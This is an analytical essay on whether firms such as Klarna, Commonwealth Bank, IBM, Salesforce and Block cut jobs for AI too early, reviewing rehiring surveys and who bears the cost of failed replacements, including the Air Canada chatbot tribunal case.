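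Klarna's leaders had a reason to publicise all this, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors usually pay more for a technology company with falling costs than for a lender. In December 2024, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that AI could already do all the jobs that people do. Klarna filed for a New York listing in March 2025, postponed it in April when new US tariffs disrupted markets, and completed it in September.

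In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when organising customer service, which had made the service worse. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* that Klarna began recruiting human agents again that year. The company wanted customers to always be able to reach a person, and it started with a small group of remote workers who could choose their hours.

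If Siemiatkowski had cared only about the listing price, he would not have made this admission four months before the listing. He may have thought that investors would find out anyway, or that customers mattered more.

Klarna did not go back to its old way of working. In November 2025, it said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60m, and that its own workforce had fallen to about 2,900. Revenue in the previous quarter was 26% higher than a year earlier. The company made a loss, largely because it set aside more money for loans that might not be repaid, which has little to do with customer service.

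Klarna therefore seems to have been right about routine questions but wrong about some of the harder ones. A satisfaction score averaged over 2.3 million chats can look good even when the few customers with a disputed payment or a stolen account get poor help. Klarna could probably have found the problem sooner by scoring those conversations separately before it reduced the staff who handled them.

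### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs. It said that a new AI voice bot that answers customers' phone calls had reduced the number of calls by 2,000 a week. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the bank was offering call-centre staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones at the time.

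The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing and took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, the bank cancelled the cuts, admitted its assessment had been wrong and apologised to the workers. They could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week only weakly supports cutting 45 jobs. It amounts to about nine calls per working day for each of those workers. If an agent normally handles 40 calls a day, the voice bot had replaced the work of ten agents. Cutting the other 35 jobs would make sense only if the calls were unusually long or the bank had other reasons to think it needed fewer people.

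The bank's leaders seem to have had little to gain from the cut. If each job cost A$100,000 a year, the cut would have saved A$4.5m, or about 0.04% of the A$10.25bn in cash profit the bank reported for the year. That is too little to noticeably increase a chief executive's bonus or the value of their shares. A call-centre manager with a cost target might have had a stronger motive, but nobody outside the bank knows who proposed the cut or how the bank paid that person.

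This is the clearest premature replacement of the six, because the bank could have seen its mistake in its own phone queues and overtime bills, without running a pilot. The case is weaker evidence about AI itself, since the voice bot may have handled its 2,000 calls well while other customers called more often.

The mistake was also cheap to correct. The union objected within weeks, before the bank had lost most of the people it needed, and 45 jobs are too few to affect the financial results of a bank that size. Without a union, the bank might have covered the shortage with overtime for months and never announced the mistake.

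### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford used AI tools to help check the quality of its vehicles, but they performed worse than the company expected. In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers, according to Bussewitz. Charles Poon, who runs Ford's vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product by introducing AI and giving it the design requirements.

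Many retellings add that Ford had fired these engineers and replaced them with AI. Illingworth writes that the company "let go of the veteran engineers" who used to check quality, but also that only some of the 350 were former employees. Those whom Ford promoted already worked there. The former employees might have retired, accepted a payment to leave or lost their jobs in ordinary cost-cutting. In 2022, for example, Ford cut about 3,000 salaried and contract jobs to save money as it moved towards electric vehicles. Neither account shows that Ford dismissed any engineer because AI could do the job.

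Ford still made a mistake that matters for replacement by assuming that its design requirements contained what its experienced engineers knew. An engineer who has seen a door seal fail in three earlier models will check the seal on the fourth, even if no document requires it. Rohde's capability debt builds up in the same way.

Illingworth gives only vague dates, describing a shift towards automated checks over several years, so some of the tools were probably much older than the best AI of 2026.

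A carmaker's managers could gain from cutting inspection too early because defects take time to appear. Ford's basic warranty lasts three years. The company sets aside money for repairs when it sells a car, but it estimates the amount partly from past claims. A new kind of defect can therefore reduce profit long after the cut in inspection has raised it. The same delay makes a one-year bonus dangerous at the support company. There is no evidence that the delay influenced anyone at Ford.

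The results since then look good. Ford came first among mainstream brands in the 2026 J.D. Power study of new-car quality, for the first time in 16 years. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said lower warranty and recall costs were saving hundreds of millions of dollars. If the 350 engineers each cost $200,000 a year, or $70m in total, they would pay for themselves even if they produced only a fraction of the saving.

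It is unclear how much credit the engineers deserve for the ranking. It came out the same week as Poon's comments and measures cars that customers already own, so engineers who started that June can't have influenced it. They may have started earlier, though, as June may only be when Ford talked about hiring them. A Ford spokesperson credited both AI and the engineers' expertise. Ford appears to have kept using the AI and added people who could tell when it was wrong.

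### IBM's 8,000 workers

In May 2023, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs, such as those in human resources. IBM had about 26,000 workers in these jobs, and Krishna said AI and automation could replace 30% of them over five years, which would be 7,800 jobs. He did not say that IBM had fired anyone. His forecast is probably the source of the number in a story that spread widely in 2025, which claimed that IBM had replaced 8,000 workers with AI and then had to hire just as many back.

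In 2025, Krishna told The Wall Street Journal that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human-resources employees. He also said that IBM's total employment had risen because it had used the savings to hire more programmers and salespeople. Neither this interview nor the one in 2023 describes IBM firing 8,000 people and rehiring them, though a reader could conclude that by combining the 2023 forecast with the 2025 hiring.

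The AI that IBM used, AskHR, answers employees' questions about things like holidays and pay. IBM developed it over several years, starting before ChatGPT existed. Illingworth reports that it now answers 94% of questions without passing them to a person. This is not a success rate, because it includes questions where the employee got a wrong answer and gave up, and excludes those the system correctly sent to a specialist.

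Besides saving on wages, IBM's leaders could use a successful replacement in their own offices to advertise the similar software that IBM sells to other businesses. But the job cut was small, and IBM could easily check the results because the system served its own employees.

In February 2026, IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, including for jobs that people say AI can do. Illingworth counts this as a reversal. It would be one if IBM were refilling the human-resources jobs that AskHR had replaced, but the plan covers entry-level hiring across a company of about 270,000 people. Even a company that was pleased with its AI would hire this way if it worried about running short of experienced staff in ten years.

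For routine questions, IBM's replacement looks well timed. The case for calling it premature rests mostly on 8,000 layoffs that did not take place.

### Salesforce's support staff

Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in the late summer of 2025 that the company had cut its customer-support workforce from about 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed "less heads". The AI involved was Agentforce, Salesforce's own product, which the company had put on its customer help site in October 2024.

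News reports described this as 4,000 layoffs, but Salesforce said it was receiving fewer support cases, had stopped refilling many support jobs and had moved hundreds of people into other work, such as sales. It has not said how many of the 4,000 lost their jobs. The difference matters because a company that shrinks a team over a year as people leave can watch how the AI performs and stop if service gets worse.

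Salesforce's leaders stood to gain more from announcing that AI had replaced support staff than from saving the wages. At $100,000 a job, 4,000 jobs cost $400m a year, or about 1% of the company's revenue. Salesforce also wants to sell Agentforce to thousands of other companies, and its own support desk is the most convenient example to show them. The stock option award tied partly to Agentforce revenue gives executives a personal interest in those sales. They could therefore benefit from appearing to have replaced support staff successfully, even if the replacement saved no money.

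That is also a reason to be cautious about Salesforce's claims, but they may still be true. Salesforce knows its own product unusually well and would be embarrassed in front of its customers if its help site stopped working.

Salesforce announced 133 more job cuts in San Francisco, Seattle and Bellevue in August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026). The cut is too small for a company of that size to show whether the AI works. Better evidence would be whether customers with difficult problems now wait longer, and whether those who contact support often are less likely to renew their contracts. Many business customers sign contracts for a year or more, so some who were unhappy in late 2025 will only recently have had the chance to leave.

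### Why Block cut 4,000 jobs

Block, which runs the payment services Square and Cash App, is the main apparent counterexample to the idea that large AI layoffs come too early. On 26 February 2026, it announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Its profits have since beaten its forecasts, and it has not had to rehire most of the people it laid off.

Block had been using its own AI agent, goose, for about 18 months. Goose carries out tasks such as writing code and runs on other companies' language models, which then improved. *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that Block's leaders tried new AI tools over the holidays at the end of 2025 and came back convinced that the company should be much smaller. The article names the models as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3. Both came out in early February 2026,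 so the executives were probably using the previous versions in December.

Dorsey and his colleagues then asked how few people they would need to keep the service running, comply with regulators, and meet their growth commitments to investors while rebuilding the company around AI. They decided to cut about 40% of the staff, which left some spare people in case of mistakes. They went from exploring the idea to carrying it out in three weeks.

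Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, described a slower process in an interview for *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026). She called the change "a two-year journey" and said that leaders across the company had planned the cuts for their own teams, with no percentage target set from above. Both accounts could be true if the company prepared for two years and then decided in three weeks. An investigator would want to check whether the 40% figure came before or after the teams' plans.

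Ahuja also said that productivity per engineer had risen by 40% since September, but that was not enough to justify the whole cut. A team that is 40% more productive can do the same work with about 29% fewer people. With 40% fewer people, each remaining person must produce 67% more. Unless Block had too many engineers or intended to drop some of their work, it was counting on further productivity gains, so the cut was partly an anticipatory layoff.

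By mid-April, the number of software changes per engineer at Block had risen to more than 2.5 times its January level, according to Block's *Form 8-K* (2026). This is a poor measure of useful work, since AI makes small changes easy, and some of the rise may reflect changes that AI made almost by itself. Still, the rise suggests that the company's bet on its engineers was not reckless.

Engineers were only some of the people who left, and neither figure says anything about how well AI could do the other jobs.

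### Overhiring at Block

Some of the jobs may have been surplus even without AI. Block had 13,000 employees in late 2023, when Dorsey wrote that the company had grown much faster than its business. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged.

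Dorsey admits Block hired too many people during the pandemic, but says this doesn't explain everything. As evidence, Ahuja cites gross profit per employee, which stayed near $500,000 from 2019 through the years of fast hiring, then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1m in 2025. It would reach about $2m in 2026 if the company met its targets.

The last step comes mostly from dividing by fewer employees. When a company removes 40% of its staff and gross profit grows by 20%, gross profit per employee doubles, whether people or AI do the work. If Block had kept all 10,000 employees and earned the same gross profit, the figure would have been about $1.25m. The earlier rise is better evidence of efficiency, but it would also have happened if Block had been removing people it did not need.

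If overhiring explains much of the cut, Block is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because its success would be little evidence that AI can replace workers a company still needs.

### What Block's leaders stood to gain

Dorsey has for years taken a token salary of $2.75 and no bonus or new share awards, so a bonus doesn't explain his decision. But he owns a large stake in Block, which pays its other top executives largely in shares.

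Block's shares closed at $54.53 before the announcement and rose to nearly $69 in after-hours trading (Kurtenbach 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). By the next day, the gain had shrunk to nearly 18% (Angelo 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*). The reaction was unusually strong, since share prices on average barely move after AI layoffs.

The size of the jump suggests that investors believed the savings were real. Block has about 600m shares, so the after-hours rise added about $8.7bn to its value. The company later estimated that the cut would save $800m to $900m a year. Saving $850m a year for ever would be worth $8.5bn before tax, at a 10% discount rate. But Block announced strong results and a higher profit forecast at the same time, so the layoffs don't account for the whole rise.

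Block's share buybacks make it less likely that Dorsey cut jobs to raise the share price temporarily. The managers in Stein's model expect to sell shares soon, but Block was buying its own, and spent $701m on them in the first half of the year. A company that plans to buy back shares pays less if the price stays low. Executives who planned to sell some of their own shares would still have gained from the rise, so records of their sales in the following months would be better evidence of their motives than their interviews.

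### What Block's results show

Block's gross profit rose by 27% in the first quarter of 2026, 25% in the second and 22% in the third, compared with a year earlier. The company raised its forecast for the year three times after the layoffs. In November, it forecast $12.63bn for the year (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*) and growth of 15% for 2027.

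Profit looks very different depending on what it includes:

| | Adjusted operating income | Operating income before adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | $550m | $484m |
| First quarter of 2026 | $728m | −$172m |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $864m | $447m |

Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) leaves restructuring costs out of its adjusted profit, as many companies do. In the first three quarters of 2026, the company left out about $1.5bn in contingencies, restructuring and other charges, but the February layoffs account for only $495m of that, in restructuring charges. Legal costs make up much of the rest. In November, for example, Block agreed to pay $442.5m to settle a shareholder lawsuit, according to secwatch.observer's *Block agrees to pay $442.5M to settle federal securities class action* (2026). That lawsuit covers people who bought shares between 2020 and August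 2024, long before the layoffs.

The layoffs cost $495m, which Block would recover in about seven months if the savings are as large as it estimates, so waiting would have been expensive. Suppose a botched cut would have cost Block $2bn in lost customers and rehiring, and a six-month trial would have revealed the problem in time. If the AI turned out to be good, the trial would have delayed $425m of savings. The trial would have been worth running only if the chance of a botched cut was above about 18%.

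Savings from the layoffs explain only part of Block's higher profit. Adjusted operating income rose by $443m, or 92%, in the third quarter. Savings of $850m a year would contribute about $210m a quarter, nearly half of that rise, so profit would have grown substantially even without the layoffs. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise almost entirely to Cash App's lending, which seems to overstate lending's share.

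Block's adjusted operating expenses were 16% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier because the company spent more on marketing and lost more on loans. These increases outweighed a 16% drop in product development costs, which came mainly from employing fewer people.

Block's shares later fell by almost 2% after its second-quarter results, even though it had beaten forecasts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Block shares slip despite second-quarter beat and raised 2026 guidance* (2026). They rose by 15.3% to $87.63 on 4 November, the day after the third-quarter results, according to SmartArena's *Block* (2026). That was about 61% above the price before the layoffs, but eight months of other news could also have affected it.

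### Where hidden costs would appear

Block rehired some of the 4,000 people it had laid off, but far too few to count as a reversal. It had brought back about four within weeks, one of whom said that managers had blamed a clerical error, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). Dorsey later admitted that the company had made mistakes in its calculations.

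If the cut did cause lasting damage, it could show up in Block's lending. In the second quarter, Block's losses on transactions, loans and customers' unpaid balances rose by 99%, while its consumer lending grew by 59%. In the third, losses rose by 66% and lending by 40%. Having fewer or less experienced risk staff could cause losses to grow faster than lending, but so could a move into riskier lending that Block had planned anyway. The company says that loss rates on its main loan product remain healthy. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to compare loans of the same type, made to similar customers, before and after February.

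In January 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Block to pay up to $175m, partly because its Cash App service had done too little to help customers who lost money to fraud. If these customer service problems returned, they would not be visible in gross profit for some time. They would appear sooner in complaints to regulators and in how long customers wait to recover stolen money.

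Block's software seems to have become more reliable. In the first quarter, a change to the software was more than 40% less likely to cause an incident than in the previous quarter. But the first quarter includes nearly two months before the layoffs, and Block also made more changes. If it lost 40% of its engineers and each remaining engineer made 2.5 times as many changes, the total number of changes would rise by 50%. With 40% fewer incidents per change, the number of incidents would then fall by only about 10%, though that would still be a good result for a much smaller team.

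The costs of losing people and their knowledge would take the longest to appear. Ahuja acknowledged that the remaining employees would have more work in the short term. If the best of them leave, or if Block quietly hires contractors to do the old work, it will save less. Ordinary hiring would not be a sign of failure, because Block said from the start that it would keep hiring salespeople and AI engineers.

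In November 2026, Block cut jobs again, in customer operations, risk operations and a department that produces training and other content. Baller Alert, citing Business Insider, reports that an internal message referred to better tools for routine tasks but did not name AI. Block has not said how many people lost their jobs.

The new cuts might mean that the first round went well and that AI can now do more. They also weaken Dorsey's argument for acting all at once. In February, he wrote that "repeated rounds of cuts are destructive to morale", as a reason to make one large cut instead of several small ones with time to learn in between. If Block was going to need another round within nine months anyway, it gave up some of the value of waiting for a smaller benefit to morale. The latest cuts also fall on risk and customer operations, where damage would be hardest to see in the company's profits.

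### A judgement on each case

These judgements depend on what each company could have known when it acted, not on how the cut turned out:

| Company | AI and date | What happened to the jobs | Timing | Did incentives matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Chat assistant, early 2024 | Hired some agents again, but kept most of the savings | Well timed for routine questions, probably premature for harder ones | The planned listing gave a motive, but no proof that it mattered |
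| Commonwealth Bank | Voice bot, mid-2025 | Restored all 45 | Premature | Too little at stake for top executives; local managers' rewards unknown |
| Ford | Quality-checking tools, several years up to 2026 | Hired or promoted 350 engineers | Undetermined, because no AI layoff has been shown | Not shown |
| IBM | AskHR, improved over several years | Replaced a couple of hundred jobs and hired elsewhere | Well timed for routine questions | Selling similar software gave a motive, but no harm is evident |
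| Salesforce | Agentforce, from October 2024 | About 4,000 fewer support jobs, not all through layoffs | Undetermined | Selling Agentforce gave a strong motive to announce success; effect on timing not shown |
| Block | In-house agent and the models of winter 2025–26 | Cut more than 4,000, rehired about four, then cut more | Undetermined, but well timed on the financial results so far | Share price gave a motive; Dorsey had no bonus at stake |

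Commonwealth Bank made the clearest mistake, though its top executives had almost nothing to gain from it. Klarna, Salesforce and Block had much stronger reasons to impress investors or customers, and most of their replacements have lasted. This is weak evidence against the idea that incentives are the main cause of early cuts, because companies with the most to gain from looking successful also have the most reason to keep quiet about failures, which a bank with a strong union can't easily do.

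## How many AI layoffs are reversed

About three in ten employers that cut jobs after adopting AI say they have since refilled some of them. The share of dismissed workers who get their old jobs back is probably much smaller. In the best records, it is about 5%, though they cover layoffs of every kind. Other widely quoted figures reach two-thirds, largely because they count companies instead of workers.

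Suppose three companies each cut 100 jobs because of AI. The first later refills 30 of them, the second refills 60 and the third refills none. Together, the first two ask 30 former employees to come back, and 12 accept. New hires fill the other 78 jobs.

| What a researcher counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Companies that refilled at least a quarter of the jobs | 67% |
| Jobs that the companies refilled | 30% |
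| Former employees whom the companies asked back | 10% |
| Former employees who returned | 4% |

If the third company had cut 1,000 jobs instead of 100, two-thirds of the companies would still have rehired, but they would have refilled only 7.5% of the jobs, and 1% of the workers would have returned.

### What employers say about refilling jobs

The staffing firm Robert Half reports that 3 in 10 managers who cut positions after implementing AI have since restored them. In a later US survey by the firm, 32% of hiring managers who had made such cuts were rehiring for the same or similar roles, according to WPXI. The Canadian figure was 34%, from a survey of 1,365 hiring managers, many of whom had cut no jobs (HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*). Robert Half earns money when employers hire, so it benefits from reporting that they still need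 people. It also counts jobs cut "after" implementing AI, and some managers may have cut them for other reasons.

Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, surveyed 300 US human resources managers in September 2025 and got a similar result. Among organisations that had made redundancies because AI promised to save money, 32% had to rehire staff, according to Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026). That percentage may be based on few organisations. Economic conditions and restructuring were the main reasons for 74% of redundancies, which leaves at most 26% for AI and everything else. If that 26% represents 78 organisations, about 25 of them rehired staff, and chance alone could move the 32% by about 10 percentage points either way.

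Careerminds, which sells career support for dismissed workers, reports a much higher figure. In February 2026 it surveyed 600 HR professionals whose organisations had made layoffs in the past year, and just over three-quarters said that technology such as AI was a reason. *AI-led layoffs* (2026) reports that 32.7% of the companies with AI layoffs had refilled between a quarter and half of the roles, and 35.6% had refilled more than half. News reports add these together when they say "two-thirds", which is therefore the share of companies that refilled at least a quarter of the roles. If the companies had all cut the same number of jobs, they would have refilled between 26% and 60% of them overall.

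Part of the gap between Robert Half and Careerminds may arise because Robert Half surveyed hiring managers, who usually answer for one team, while Careerminds surveyed HR professionals, who usually answer for the whole company. Suppose a company cuts jobs in three teams of equal size, and each team has an independent 30% chance of refilling all of its jobs. There is a 66% chance that at least one team does so, which is close to Careerminds' figure. But only 22% of such companies would refill more than half of the jobs, so the difference in respondents can't explain the whole gap.

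Some of Careerminds' other results are weaker than they look. Only 2.1% of companies waited more than a year to rehire, but everyone surveyed had made layoffs within the past year, so few could have waited that long. Careerminds also says that 75% of organisations found the cuts cost more than they saved, but in its own figures only 31% lost money after rehiring, while 42% broke even and 27% came out ahead.

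News reports add further errors. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) writes that about two-thirds of the organisations had rehired some of the laid-off employees, but Careerminds counted roles, which new people could have filled. The article also wrongly treats all 600 respondents as having cut jobs for AI.

### Whether the 55% comes from one survey or two

Articles often report that 55% of employers regret AI layoffs. Some credit Orgvue and others credit Forrester, a research and advisory firm, but the figure probably comes from a single survey.

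Only Orgvue's version has a known method. In February and March 2025, the polling firm Vitreous World surveyed 1,163 senior leaders at medium and large organisations in eight countries and territories. Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant when bringing* (2025) reports that 39% had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and that 55% of those admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies. That is about 250 people, or 21% of everyone surveyed. They may have meant that they should have kept the jobs, or only that they had dismissed the wrong people.

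Forrester's version of the 55% figure appeared about six months later. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* attributes it to a Forrester report and mentions Orgvue's survey as separate research. Recruiting News Network says it comes from Forrester's own survey. The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less* still credited Forrester alone in August 2026. None of the three gives a sample size or the question asked. Forrester's public summary, *Predictions 2026*, doesn't include the figure, and the full report is available only to clients.

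The identical percentage and the order of publication suggest that Forrester was quoting Orgvue, though Forrester also runs its own surveys and could have found the figure independently. Until Forrester publishes a sample and a survey question, the two versions should count as one piece of evidence.

### Gartner's survey and the forecasts

Many employers have no AI layoffs to reverse. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20% had reduced the number of agents because of AI, while 55% were handling more customers with stable staffing. When Gartner (2026) included layoffs that leaders planned to make by early 2027, the share was 31%.

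The other Gartner survey, in which 80% of companies had cut staff, covered a very different group. Its 350 companies all had at least $1bn in revenue and were already using or piloting automation, according to ITPro's *Enterprises keep cutting staff for AI*.

Gartner has also made three forecasts that are easy to confuse:

- In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that half of the organisations expecting to cut their customer service workforce significantly would abandon those plans by 2027. These are layoffs that would never happen.
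- In February 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that had cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. TechSpot adds that the refilled jobs would have new names.
- In September 2026, Gartner predicted that employers would need to rehire 30% of the employees they had laid off because AI replaced them by 2029, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026).

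Forrester expects employers to reverse half of all layoffs attributed to AI, with many of the restored jobs moved offshore or paid less. Gartner's February forecast is about companies, its September forecast is about employees, and Forrester's is about layoffs, so all three could be right. They are predictions rather than measurements, and both firms sell advice to employers worried about getting AI wrong.

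### What employment records show

*Layoff Boomerangs*, by the workforce analytics software company Visier, uses records of 2.4 million employees at 142 organisations rather than a survey. It finds that employers later rehired about 5.3% of the people they had laid off. Visier counted people who returned within 15 months, using data from 2018 to 2024, according to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back to*.

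Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the 5.3% mainly measures ordinary rehiring, such as after orders recover or a company has cut too deeply. At that rate, 16 of the 300 workers in the three-company example would have returned even if AI had nothing to do with their layoffs. Only 12 did, so their return wouldn't be evidence that the AI had failed. Jacobs reports in *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short* that Visier's rate held steady for several years and has recently begun to rise. Failed AI replacements could be one reason, but Visier's figures don't separate AI layoffs from others.

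The 5.3% also leaves out jobs refilled with new employees, contractors or offshore staff. If the support company replaced its 100 dismissed agents with 100 new ones, Visier's measure would show no rehiring.

Counting refilled jobs, by contrast, can overstate reversals because employers hire all the time. James and Pendell, in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, cite official figures of 5.5 million hires and 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in the United States in March 2026. A company that cuts 100 jobs and hires 40 people the next spring may be growing, or replacing people who resigned.

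Visier found that companies were more than twice as likely to rehire high performers as other laid-off staff, and takes this as a sign that companies dismiss the wrong people. But a company with a few jobs to refill would naturally call its best former employees first, even if the original layoff was sensible.

### Workers who say their employer asked them back

The research firm Propeller Insights surveyed 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in Britain online in June and July 2026 for SHL, which sells tests for assessing employees. SmarterArticles reports that 19% of the American respondents and 13% of the British said an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back.

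In the headline of *'AI rebounding'*, a Fortune article (Hong, 2026), this figure becomes nearly 20% of US workers "replaced by AI". SmarterArticles reports it as a share of all the Americans surveyed, most of whom had presumably never lost a job to AI.

Read that way, the figure is far too high for the US as a whole. US employers have about 159 million people on their payrolls, and 19% of them would be about 30 million. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 87,714 AI-attributed job cuts in 2026 through the end of May, according to Forkast, and about 72,000 in the three years before. Challenger misses many cuts, but 30 million would be nearly 190 times its combined count. At the March 2026 rate, US layoffs and discharges for all reasons would take about 16 months to reach 30 million.

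Some respondents may have counted a task that AI took over or a move to another team. Others may have answered carelessly, which can greatly inflate the result when the true share is tiny. If 1% of workers had had this experience and a tenth of the rest ticked the box by mistake, the survey would show about 11%. The stated 5% margin of error doesn't cover mistakes like these.

SHL's results are more useful as a guide to what returning workers want. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that among workers whose employers had asked them back, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security and 40% wanted to know exactly how AI would be used in their role. Among the Americans, 30% wanted an apology or acknowledgement from the company's leaders. Only 8% of the combined group would refuse to return on any terms. However, if many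 respondents misunderstood the first question, some of these answers come from people who never had to decide whether to return.

In Visier's records, employees who returned got an average raise of 5%, compared with 2% for colleagues who had stayed. For the support company, a 5% raise for 100 returning agents would cost $0.3m a year. A 20% raise would cost $1.2m a year, on top of the $1.5m it takes to rebuild the team. Brooks Holtom, a management professor quoted by Bussewitz, suggests that workers ask for a one-year renewable contract with a payment if the company ends it early. The payment would also make a second premature cut more expensive.

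### What regret shows about timing

Employers can regret even well-judged layoffs. Suppose many companies had the same figures as the support company, and each skipped the pilot only when the lower failure rate was more than about 71% likely. Up to about 29% of them would still get the higher rate and have reason to rehire.

Good decisions at companies like this one could therefore produce a reversal rate close to Robert Half's 3 in 10. A true failure rate of 55% would be too high and suggest that many companies had cut too early, but Orgvue's 55% covers wrong decisions of any kind. The acceptable failure rate also differs between companies, and is higher where layoffs cost little to undo, as with Klarna's outside contractors.

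Careerminds reports that more than nine in ten HR leaders would handle AI layoffs differently. About half of all respondents wanted only selective changes, such as cutting different roles, which doesn't mean they thought the cuts came too soon. HR staff may also be more willing to criticise a layoff than the executives who ordered it. Executives have reason to hide their regrets. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that some companies reverse the cuts quietly because their shareholders had liked them.

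Survey answers about what companies knew beforehand are better evidence that they cut jobs too early. In Orgvue's survey of HR managers, 23% of companies that made layoffs had relied on general assumptions about AI instead of analysing the roles. In Careerminds' survey, 54% said a clearer understanding of AI's capabilities would have led to better-informed decisions. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* describes clients whose chief executives have told them to replace a fifth of the staff with AI. It reports that nine times out of ten, these clients have no tested AI system ready to do the work. Clients who ask for help are probably less prepared than most companies. If a company without a tested system later rehires, the reversal is weak evidence about AI, because no AI had taken over the jobs.

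Tori Paulman, a Gartner analyst quoted by SmarterArticles, said that more than half of Gartner's enterprise clients had received a savings target to meet through AI. But the published survey results don't compare managers who had targets or bonuses at stake with managers who didn't, so they can't show whether incentives made reversals more common.

### Records that would settle the rate

To measure how many AI layoffs employers reverse, researchers would need to track the tasks as well as the workers. For each job cut, they would record its tasks, the reason the company gave internally at the time and whether an AI system was already doing the work. They would then check who did those tasks over the next two or three years, including contractors, offshore staff and new employees with different job titles.

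They would also need a comparison group of similar jobs that the same companies cut for other reasons. If companies refilled 30% of the jobs they cut for AI and 20% of the others, only the 10-percentage-point difference might be due to AI. The sample would have to include companies that never announced their layoffs or rehiring, since those that make the news are unlikely to be typical.

Visier and payroll companies already hold much of the information about who left and who came back. They would also need contractors' invoices and records of when each AI system took over which tasks.

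## Who pays when the replacement fails

A company has a reason to reverse a failed replacement only if the failures cost it enough. They may also hurt customers, dismissed workers, other businesses and taxpayers. Surveys of rehiring therefore miss failures that mainly hurt these groups. Economists use the term externality for a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who had no part in it.

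Because of externalities, a replacement can come too early for society even when the manager who orders it does exactly what shareholders would want. Tying the manager's pay more closely to the company's long-run value would not prevent such a replacement.

### When customers absorb half the cost

So far, the support company has paid the full $50 for each extra failure. Suppose customers instead bear half of that cost, through repeat calls, wrong charges they never dispute and refunds they never get. Each failure then costs the company $25, and its break-even excess failure rate doubles from 9% to 18%.

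| Excess failure rate | Company, per year | Customers, per year | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +$3.25m | −$1.25m | +$2.0m |
| 9% | +$2.25m | −$2.25m | 0 |
| 15% | +$0.75m | −$3.75m | −$3.0m |
| 18% | 0 | −$4.5m | −$4.5m |

At 15%, the company gains $0.75m a year from an AI system that costs the company and its customers $3.0m between them.

The company also loses its reason to run the pilot. Over two years, the company now expects to gain $3.5m from replacing the agents at once and $1.15m from the pilot. If the rate turns out to be 15%, the company doesn't rehire the agents, because the AI still saves it money. When customers' losses are included, replacing at once loses an expected $1.0m, while the pilot gains $0.4m. Over a longer period, the company would replace its agents even if a pilot revealed the 15% rate.

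Competition might force the company to pass its savings on through lower prices, but that would only move the loss from customers to the company. All customers would benefit from the lower prices, while the failures would still hurt the particular people who needed help.

### An airline chatbot and an $812 award

Customers can sometimes make a company pay for its chatbot's mistakes, but the sums may be too small to change the company's behaviour. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel.

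Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a partial refund within days. The airline refused, though an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt said they had not accepted.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was the difference in fares and the rest was interest and tribunal fees. Moffatt, the passenger, received nothing for the time spent on the dispute, which ended 15 months after the first booking.

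Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it before ChatGPT came out, and nothing in the decision suggests that the airline had replaced staff with it. The case is therefore evidence about who pays for a wrong answer, but not about how often today's AI gives one.

If a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers in the same way and ten of them win the same award, the company pays about C$8,100, while the customers lose about C$651,000 in total before the awards. Few people will spend months pursuing C$651, especially if they don't realise the chatbot was wrong.

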